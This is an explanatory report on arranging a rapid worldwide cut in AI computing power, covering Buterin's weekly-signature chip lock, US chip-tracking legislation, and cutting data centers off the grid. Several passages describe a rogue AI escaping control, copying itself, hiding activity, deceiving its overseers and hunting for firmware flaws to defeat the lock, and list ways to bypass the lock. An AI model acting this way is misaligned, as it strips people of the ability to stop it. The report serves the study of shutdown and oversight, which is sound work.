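# Emergency cuts in AI computing power: how a rapid worldwide reduction could be arranged and what it would cost

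## What a compute cut is and how much there is to cut

Compute is the processing power available to train or run AI systems. A compute cut is a reduction in the compute that anyone can use, whatever they were using it for. An emergency cut is very large, fast, worldwide and temporary. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the clearest version in January 2025, when he asked for the ability to cut the world's compute by about 90–99% for one to two years. The purpose is to gain time if an AI system or the whole course of AI development turns out to be dangerous and nothing more precise will stop it. Nobody has yet built the means to do this.

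An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training computes or improves those numbers, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One such operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so companies use AI chips, which are designed for it. The standard example is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a company can switch them from one to the other within weeks.

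AI also needs data and algorithms, but these are information. A government can forbid people to publish a training method, but it can't take the method back from everyone who has read it. Chips are physical objects that stop working when their electricity is cut off. They can also be counted, so a rule can set a numerical limit. This is one reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling compute, which it calls a "quantifiable input". Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, searches satellite photographs for their rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and adjacent electrical substations, according to its *Methodology*. The supply is concentrated too, with five designers accounting for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according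 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

### Use, stock and flow

A government that wants less compute in the world could reduce the use of existing chips, the installed stock, or the flow of new chips. Reducing use leaves the chips in place but idle, because someone has cut their power, their operators have obeyed an order to stop, or a lock inside each chip prevents it from running without authorization. The installed stock is all the AI chips that still work, and it shrinks when people destroy or scrap them. The flow is the new chips that factories produce.

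Compute use can fall within minutes and recover almost as quickly, which suits a temporary cut. Destroying the stock of chips takes longer and can't be undone. Stopping the flow of new chips leaves existing ones running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, and most of the world's chips are young because sales have grown so fast. If the factories closed tomorrow, the world would still have nearly as much compute a year later.

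The world's stock of AI compute has lately been growing about 2.5- to 3-fold a year, so two years without new chips would leave the world with between a sixth and a ninth of the compute it could otherwise expect. That is close to a 90% cut relative to the trend, even though the stock would be no smaller than it is today.

### Why a training cap is something else

Most proposals to restrain AI through compute are for a training cap, a ban on training runs above a set number of FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt large training runs but leave other uses of the chips alone. They note that regulatory proposals often use 10^25 FLOP as a first ceiling, with closer scrutiny for anything above it.

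That number sounds forbidding, but current hardware gets through it quickly. At its rated maximum an H100 performs about 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit format that most frontier training uses. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the processing power of about 1.475 million H100s. So the time it would need to reach the ceiling is:

10^25 ÷ (1.475 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 3,400 seconds

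That is just under an hour. Real training runs fall well short of the rated maximum, so a few hours is more realistic. Either way, a cap and some way of enforcing it have to be in place before the run begins.

More seriously, a training cap does nothing in an emergency about a dangerous model that is already running. Such a model has finished training and needs only inference, which the cap does not cover, and one copy can run on a single server or rack of chips. A compute cut covers both training and inference. It is also much less selective, because it stops chips that recommend videos or analyze proteins along with those that prompted the cut.

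### Three emergencies

How fast a cut has to come depends on what has gone wrong.

If a deployed system escapes its operators' control and starts attacking other computers or copying itself onto them, defenders have a matter of hours to respond. A worldwide cut is unnecessary if the system runs on servers that one company controls. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since it amounts to unplugging a cable. He thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. They work only while the defenders know where the system is running. He called doing the same thing on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

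A worldwide cut is meant for the case where the defenders don't know where the AI system is running. Even then it is imperfect, because a model needs so few chips to run that one percent of the world's chips could still hold a great many copies. The cut would limit how much the system could do and leave fewer places to search, but somebody would still have to find it.

A training run that looks dangerous allows more time to respond, perhaps days to weeks. The run usually occupies one or a few very large sites, outsiders can often identify the operator, and much of the danger comes only once the run ends and people use the model. A cap or an order to the developer would be enough here, and would do far less damage than a general cut. The case for a general cut is stronger if the developer refuses, or if several developers are close to the same result and stopping one would only give another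 the lead.

AI research that automates itself is the slowest of these emergencies. In this scenario, AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors, and progress speeds up over months to years. A cap also fits this case badly, because much of the research consists of experiments that are smaller than the headline training runs, and many of them could continue under a cap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it reports the same pattern at other labs. Slowing these experiments means reducing total compute, and over years a halt to new chips would begin to matter as much as switching off old ones.

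### From a pause to a brake

Since 2023, proposals have widened from pausing the training of the most powerful AI systems to cutting compute in general. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs carried on. Proposals for a worldwide training cap followed, and in 2024 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California worked out ways to verify and enforce one. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from that work. Buterin's proposal of January 2025 covered compute in general. By the summer of 2026 the US Congress had a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee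 in mid-September, when Hall described new calls for limits on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just written that AI progress needed to slow, and his co-founder Jack Clark had raised the possibility of mandatory kill switches. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a signal that every data-center chip would have to receive each minute to keep running. This could produce a compute cut in the full sense if enough of the world's chips depended on the signal, whereas the bill would give each developer a switch for its own systems.

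### How much compute there is

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures rely on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

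Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were running, since chips can wait weeks or months for installation. A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, puts world capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026.

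The stock tripled during 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to the latest growth figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated October 2026. If those rates held, total sales by the end of 2026 would be roughly 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents. This is an extrapolation from uncertain figures, since most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

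Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter. The five companies rent out much of this compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Orders to these five companies, all of them American, would reach most of the stock, which would make a cut easier for a government to arrange.

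The division between countries is harder to determine. Companies build data centers abroad, so who owns the chips doesn't reliably show where they are. *Compute Power by Geography*, a calculation from Epoch AI's list of chip clusters up to 2025, gives the United States 77.6% of computing power and China 10.8%, but it covers only the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and performance. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), former supercomputing powers such as the UK, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles, though customers can use many AI supercomputers from anywhere. China's real share may be higher than the public counts suggest. The Chinese total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, leaves out smuggled chips.

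If the country figures are accurate, the United States and China could not achieve a 90% cut by themselves. The United States could remove about three quarters of the world's compute by switching off every chip it has. If China did the same, the total cut would be 88%.

These are the largest single sites, according to estimates Epoch AI had published by the end of November 2026. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads add another 20–50%.

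| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, which is well under half as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2.

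Epoch AI finds that the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the flow of new chips has grown. Its list of 99 sites has 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a range of 30% to 79%. On that estimate, the five sites in the table hold only about an eighth of the world total, and a government that could switch off all 99 would roughly halve the world's AI compute. The rest is at sites Epoch AI has not mapped, many of them probably data centers below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

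How all these chips are used is the least certain part. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and training and inference in 2025, with a larger share for research the year before, but this covers only one company. The big owners rent chips to customers, run their own AI labs, and power products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI says it is unclear even which of those uses is the largest. The five best-equipped American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. An equal cut for everyone would therefore fall mostly on users far from the frontier of AI development.

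A 90% cut would also leave enough computing power for those five developers to carry on at close to their late-2025 scale, if all the remaining chips went to them. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock reaches 50 to 60 million by the end of 2026, a 90% cut would leave 5 to 6 million. A 99% cut would leave 500,000 to 600,000, slightly less than SpaceXAI alone was using at the end of 2025. At recent rates of growth, the 90% cut would set the world's compute back by two to two and a half years, and the 99% cut by four to five.

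## Vitalik Buterin's proposal for chips that need a weekly signature

The 90–99% figure comes from Buterin (2025), *d/acc*, which mainly argues for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving a central authority control of them. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They liked the defensive technologies but thought AI might match human abilities within three years, before anyone could finish building them. So Buterin considered which regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

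Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which would let the victims of an AI system sue for damages. He would place it mainly on users, because they decide what the system does, but also on the companies that develop or offer it, because they have the money to pay. He would even consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to do great harm, to give them a reason to secure it. He would turn to a cut in computing power only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". He admits that liability does little against armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

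### What he proposed

Buterin thinks a cut of one or two years would be long enough to matter, because a year of emergency effort can achieve far more than many ordinary years. He mentions registering AI hardware and checking its location as simple ways to make the cut possible, then describes a stronger one. Chipmakers would add a small security chip to all new industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Buterin doesn't name them or say how they would decide to stop signing.

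A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Every chip in the world would need the same three signatures, so the bodies could not keep one company's chips running without keeping everyone's running. Buterin suggests the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would prevent the bodies from secretly passing signatures to a favored user.

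When the bodies stop signing, every locked chip stops, so the mechanism can't be set to cut computing power by a chosen amount such as 90%. Only hardware without the lock keeps running, which means consumer devices, older chips and the products of any chipmaker that stayed out. The size of the cut depends entirely on how much of the world's computing power that hardware provides.

Buterin proposed controlling hardware because he expects it to matter however AI develops. SB-1047, a bill California considered in 2024, singled out models that cost more than $100 million to train. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very strong model for $6 million, and that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to inference. A limit on total compute would cover both cases. He argues that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could easily decide a fast-moving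 fight between a runaway AI system and the people trying to stop it.

Buterin also expects the lock to be a small burden until somebody uses it, since developers would carry on as before apart from fetching the weekly signatures. He sees the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist extending the scheme to their laptops. Settling for a 90–99% cut in computing power also means that nobody has to force small countries to take part.

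His other reason is that the lock would treat everyone alike. He sees US export controls on chips as based on trusting one side and distrusting the other. He is also wary of a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force limits on China. If there have to be limits, Buterin wants every country to accept the same ones. But he calls the lock a stopgap, because he expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

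Buterin restated the idea in December 2025, just after Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on building data centers. Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (*Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). Buterin replied on X that it would be better to prepare a "pause button" for later than to slow AI development now, in Basu's paraphrase (*Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, 2025). He also wanted policymakers to distinguish between very large clusters and consumer hardware (ChainCatcher, *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction*, 2025). He has since become more favorable to slowing down early, writing in November 2026 that a slowdown in the scaling of compute "seems quite net good" (Frances, *Crypto Bubble Check*, 2026).

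### How a hardware lock works

The lock uses public-key cryptography. Each signing body generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The chipmaker writes the three public keys permanently into the security chip.

Every week the bodies publish a short message, for example "week 212", and each signs it with its private key. A data center operator downloads the message with its three signatures and passes it to the chips. The firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, checks each signature against the matching public key. It also checks that the week number is higher than the last one it accepted, so that the operator can't reuse a message. If both checks pass, the security chip resets a countdown to seven days. If the countdown reaches zero, the security chip blocks the main processor from doing any work until a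 valid message arrives.

Because the chips don't have to send anything back, the signers would learn nothing about who was running what. The message is tiny and public, so an operator could carry it into a sealed building on a memory stick.

The countdown is harder to get right than the signatures. If it measures calendar time, every chip needs a clock that its owner can't stop or set back, even with the power off. If it measures only the time the chip has been running, owners can save up old messages. Each message would allow one week of operation, so a chip that had sat unused for a year could later run for 52 weeks on the messages it had missed, even during a cut.

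Engineers usually prevent the reuse of old messages by having the device send a random number and accept only a reply that contains it. But that reply would work for only one chip, so the signers could choose whose chips to keep running, which Buterin wants to rule out. His proposal therefore seems to need a trustworthy clock in every chip.

A weekly signature also limits how quickly the bodies can stop the chips. If they decide to do so at a random point in the week, the chips will run for another three and a half days on average, and for seven at most. This is fast enough for a suspicious training run or for AI research that is gradually speeding up, but too slow for an AI system that is already copying itself onto other computers. Mark Nitzberg's idea of a signal every minute would work much faster, but an outage of a few minutes could shut down the chips by accident.

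### What chips can do now

Some of the technology for such a lock already exists. Nvidia's H100 and its successors check at startup that their firmware carries Nvidia's signature, and they can run programs in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. A lock would need similar checks, with different keys and a different consequence when a check fails.

Researchers have proposed going further with operating licenses, which would let a chip run for a limited time or amount of work before it needed a new authorization. Buterin's weekly message is a license of this kind that covers the whole world at once. Ma and Forzani (2026) report in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that surveys of the field have found that mechanisms for enforcing such rules are still mostly policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build. Their own work at Princeton University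 is on ways to slow a chip by degrees instead of stopping it. They add that any command from outside needs a cryptographic check, since an AI system or a person might try to interfere with it. The check would take very little time compared with the work the chip does.

A company can't order locked chips today. Somebody would first have to design the lock, test it against attackers and persuade every important chipmaker to include it.

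### US legislation on chip security

US lawmakers are working on the simpler of Buterin's two tools, checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

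The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that companies export. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had passed an annual defense bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

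The committee's version of the bill does not force chipmakers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea, so it falls well short of requiring a lock on chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would count "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips out of sight first. Buterin's scheme relies on random inspections for the same reason.

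The act would also work slowly. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require basic mechanisms and two years to study stronger ones, then up to two more years to require the stronger ones if it chose to. If those deadlines survive and the defense bill becomes law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms could arrive as late as the end of 2030. The act also covers only exported chips, while about three quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI could locate is in the United States.

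Chipmakers long disputed that even tracking was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

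Eastland reports that the company has since announced it will require some foreign customers that rent out AI chips to install software that can track processors for US government audits. Tracking therefore looks feasible, at least where the customer cooperates.

That isn't much evidence that a lock would work. If a tracked chip stops reporting, an auditor knows something is wrong and can investigate. A lock has to stop the chip without anyone's help, when the owner may have strong reasons to defeat it.

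### How long it would take to cover most chips

Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip carries the lock, that no older chip does, and that the world's stock of compute grows g-fold each year. After t years the stock is g^t times its original size. The old chips make up 1/g^t of it, so the locked share is:

1 − 1/g^t

Recent figures from Epoch AI suggest a g of about 2.5 to 3. The table also includes 1.5, to show what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

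| Years since the first locked chips | g = 1.5 | g = 2.5 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 84% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | 87% | 99% | 99.6% |

If the world's compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the lock would cover 90% of it after two and a half years and 99% after about five. If it grew by a factor of 3, the lock would reach 90% in a little over two years and 99% in a little over four. At a factor of 1.5, reaching 90% would take almost six years. The slower buildout that Buterin welcomed in November 2026 would therefore also delay the lock's coverage, although there would be less compute to control in the meantime.

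The formula leaves out the retirement of old chips, so coverage would rise somewhat faster than the table shows. Few unlocked chips would still be working after six years.

More importantly, it also assumes that every chipmaker takes part. If the makers of a tenth of all new computing power leave out the lock, the locked share can never pass 90%. After three years of 2.5-fold annual growth, it would be 84% instead of 94%.

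Even with full participation, the percentages overstate the lock's strength, because older chips would still work without it. Chip companies will have sold an estimated 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If every chip sold after that carried the lock, the signing bodies could shut off 94% of the world's compute three years later. The other 6% would be the 50 to 60 million older H100-equivalents, minus those that had worn out, which is probably still several times what the five best-equipped American developers had at the end of 2025.

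Until older chips wear out, a lock on new chips can cut the world's compute only to roughly what it was when chipmakers began installing the lock. At current growth, each year of delay before the first locked chip multiplies the compute outside the scheme by 2.5 or more. This is a strong reason to start early if anyone intends to adopt the scheme.

Chipmakers could try to cover existing chips with a firmware update that adds a license check. Ma and Forzani review some proposals for licensing through firmware. But owners would have to install the update, and those who planned to ignore a cut could decline.

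### Defeating the lock

A chip's owner has it for years and can take it apart. The design by Ma and Forzani assumes that an attacker may have physical access but can't alter the hardware on the chip. That is a reasonable starting point for an engineering paper, but a bold assumption about a government with its own laboratories or anyone with enough money at stake. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. People willing to take that risk would presumably pay well for a way to bypass a chip's lock.

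The lock is much harder to bypass if chipmakers build it into the processor. If it is on a separate security chip next to the processor on a circuit board, an attacker could replace that chip or imitate its signal. Either way, an operator with a million chips would have to alter them one at a time, and random inspections might catch some of the changes.

A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because once somebody found a way to skip the check, operators could use it on every chip of that model without leaving any physical trace. The chipmaker could release a fix, but again the owners would have to install it. AI systems are already good at finding software flaws, and a dangerous system might well look for this flaw first.

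Someone could also keep chips running by stealing the signing keys, but would need all three. Each body could make theft harder by dividing its private key among several people in different places. Because the same signatures work on every device, a thief could not secretly restart only a few chips if the lock also required the signatures to be published on a blockchain. Any operator willing to ignore the cut could then use the published signatures to restart its own chips.

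Attackers might also break the mathematics behind the signatures and forge them without stealing anything. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. If chipmakers had built an older method permanently into their chips, the lock could become useless while the chips still had years of use left. Allowing updates to the method and the keys would solve this but give attackers another way in.

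### Triggering it by accident or as a threat

An attacker would need three keys to keep the chips running during a cut, but would only have to stop one of the three bodies from signing to shut them all down. Ma and Forzani list a single point of failure among the drawbacks of shutting down whole chips. Buterin's scheme would have three such points, and a failure at any one of them could stop most of the world's AI computing.

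Accidents alone could make this a serious problem. Suppose each body has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given week, perhaps because of a technical fault or an internal dispute, and the failures are independent. The chance that all 156 signatures required in a year arrive is then 0.999^156, or about 86%. That leaves about a 14% chance each year of at least one accidental worldwide shutdown.

If the chips needed only two signatures out of three, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400. But a single body could no longer start a cut alone, and a thief would need only two keys. A longer countdown would give a body more time to recover from a fault, but cuts would take longer to take effect.

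Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can also cut the world's AI computing against the wishes of the other two, for as long as it likes. Buterin doesn't discuss this. He says having the capability would do developers little harm until a critical moment, but that is true only if nobody uses it as a threat. A government with influence over one of the bodies could demand concessions in return for the next signature.

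Still, the rule favors stopping, which is probably right for an emergency brake if a missed emergency would be much worse than a false alarm. A government that used the veto as blackmail would also shut down its own locked chips. This would deter it, but less so if it had a large stock of chips without locks.

### Armies and states that refuse

Buterin thinks a government ordering a shutdown would be tempted to exempt its own army. If every chip needed the same signatures, it couldn't do this at the last minute. It could still arrange the exemption years before any cut, by ordering chips made without the lock or with different keys.

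Buterin proposes random inspections, but few armies would welcome foreign inspectors into their data centers. Inspecting chip factories may be easier, since only a small number can make the most advanced chips. Factory inspections would have to begin when the signature requirement does, because inspectors who arrived later would have to find the chips made without it one site at a time.

The news site Coinlive reported a more basic objection from a reader, who told Buterin that the proposal was "naive" without military enforcement and was sure such enforcement would never come. Buterin agreed that the proposal would be hard to carry out but thought other ways of pausing AI would be harder. He replied that with a hardware lock, the important decisions come before the dangerous period begins. A state that wanted to cheat would have to make new hardware, which would take months, whereas under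 an ordinary ban it could secretly switch its old machines back on.

This is a good answer for states whose chips carry the lock, though even for them months may not be enough. A state with its own chip factories could start work on new chips the day the cut began and have them running well before a two-year cut ended. A state that had never accepted locked chips wouldn't need to make new ones, and other states couldn't use the lock to stop it.

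## Cutting the electricity to data centers

Every AI chip needs electricity, so cutting the supply would stop old chips as well as new ones, and a government wouldn't have to wait for chipmakers to install a lock. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped control. Their white paper, for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act.

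### The last of six steps

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
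| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centers | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
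| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

The first four rungs depend mainly on companies acting against their own commercial interest. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies would have little incentive to use a kill switch even if they had one, because a shutdown would lose them business. The fifth rung cuts the network connection but leaves the chips running. The system can't attack anyone outside the building, but a dangerous training run could continue.

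The authors give four reasons why officials might reach the sixth rung. The developer might refuse to act or have lost control of the system, the system might have compromised the developer's own tools, or the people in charge might fail to agree in time that there is an emergency. A capable AI system could help cause all four, for instance by deceiving the people responsible, so these problems are not independent.

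Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut power when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in a shared data center. The system breaks into a few hundred organizations, but no sign of trouble appears in the firm's records, and the original developer cannot stop it. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened civilization. Buterin's proposal is meant for something closer to such a disaster, where physical obstacles would matter more than legal ones.

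### How a data center keeps running without the grid

A large data center usually takes its electricity from a high-voltage line through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. An uninterruptible power supply between the substation and the chips takes over immediately if the grid voltage drops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the main designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some data centers use central units of 2 to 5 MW with banks of batteries, while others put a small battery unit of 3 to 4 kW in each rack. A third design uses the energy of a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts.

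The flywheel lasts for seconds and the batteries usually for minutes, which is long enough to start the generators. After that, the limit is fuel. Operators commonly store enough diesel for one to three days and arrange for deliveries if an outage lasts longer. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 1 GW would need about:

1,000,000 kW × 24 h × 0.25 L/kWh = 6 million liters a day

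Backup generators can defeat a cut that has to work within hours, but they can't keep a site of this size at full power through a cut of one or two years. They would need about 200 tanker trucks of fuel a day, which the police could easily see and stop.

An operator could make a two-day supply of backup fuel last more than six months by switching off 99% of the site. The remaining 1% could be plenty for running a finished model. A large training run is easier to stop by cutting the power because it needs most of the site. Developers also have less reason to pay for full backup at a training site, because they can resume an interrupted run from a saved copy.

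Gas plants at the data center are a harder problem, because they can run for as long as a pipeline supplies them. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over the gas turbines that supply the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. In April 2026 it counted at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Based on Epoch AI's figures for the site's size and for typical overheads, 495 MW could power the equivalent of about 390,000 to 490,000 H100s. Disconnecting Colossus 2 from the grid might therefore leave up to a third of its computing power in use. Stopping the rest would require shutting down the turbines or cutting off their gas.

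More data centers may soon generate their own power. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power from other sources to keep expanding at the current rate without taking more from the grid. Ordering the local utility to cut off a data center would become less effective with each new gas plant built on-site.

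### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and on several occasions large groups of them have switched to backup power at once. This first happened at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed. Automatic switches repeatedly reconnected the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage dropped to 25–40% of normal.

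About 1,500 MW of data centers switched to backup power. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts their number at 60. NERC found that many had controls that count voltage disturbances. After three within a minute, these typically switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours.

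The largest event came on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line at 7:56 a.m. About 3,800 MW of data centers switched to backup power, and their operators returned them to the grid within 30 minutes, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts an earlier event on February 17, 2025, at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

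Colgan and colleagues argue that disconnection might not stop an AI system, citing two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running. The Virginia cases support this claim for the first few hours of a cut, but they are weaker evidence about a deliberate cut lasting days, because the grid was available again almost immediately. In 2024 the data centers' own equipment had disconnected them, so their operators could reconnect when they chose.

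### What losing gigawatts does to the grid

At every moment, a power grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. If gigawatts of demand disappear, the power stations briefly produce too much. The surplus speeds up their generators, which raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal level (60 Hz in North America). Operators and automatic controls then have to reduce output.

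Cutting the demand also raises the voltage. Voltage normally drops along a power line as electricity flows through it, and utilities compensate with devices called capacitor banks. When less power flows, the voltage drops less, and the capacitor banks push it too high.

In July 2026, data centers drawing 2,970 MW left the grid at about 7:56:33. The resulting high voltage led a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to leave 67 seconds later, according to a preliminary timeline from the local utility, Dominion. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the measured drop in total demand.) To lower the voltage, automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and operators switched on reactors. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

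The grid suffered no serious harm, but a worldwide compute cut would remove far more demand. For a rough idea of the effect:

rise in frequency ≈ lost demand ÷ β

Here β is the loss of demand that raises the frequency by 1 Hz. In July 2024 a loss of 1,500 MW raised it to 60.047 Hz, which gives a β of about 32,000 MW per hertz. The 2026 event gives about 41,000. Both figures assume the frequency was exactly 60 Hz beforehand. The 99 large sites on Epoch AI's list draw roughly 20 GW in total. If the eastern US grid suddenly lost 20 GW of demand, its frequency would rise by 0.5 to 0.6 Hz. This is only a guide to the scale, because the sites are spread over several separate grids and a grid doesn't respond in exact proportion to the loss.

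Reliability rules require generators on the eastern grid to stay connected indefinitely only up to about 60.5 Hz. If too many disconnected to avoid damage, the surplus of power would become a shortage and could cause blackouts. In a similar situation in 2024, blackouts across Virginia might have followed if operators had not quickly reduced the supply, according to Data Center Dynamics.

A staged cut avoids most of this danger. If operators cut demand by 1.5 GW at a time, a drop the grid has already handled without warning, and waited ten minutes between steps, removing 20 GW would take 14 steps and a little over two hours. With advance notice, they could reduce generation and demand together and go faster. The two-hour delay would matter if the aim were to stop an AI system that is copying itself, but it would hardly matter for a cut lasting a year.

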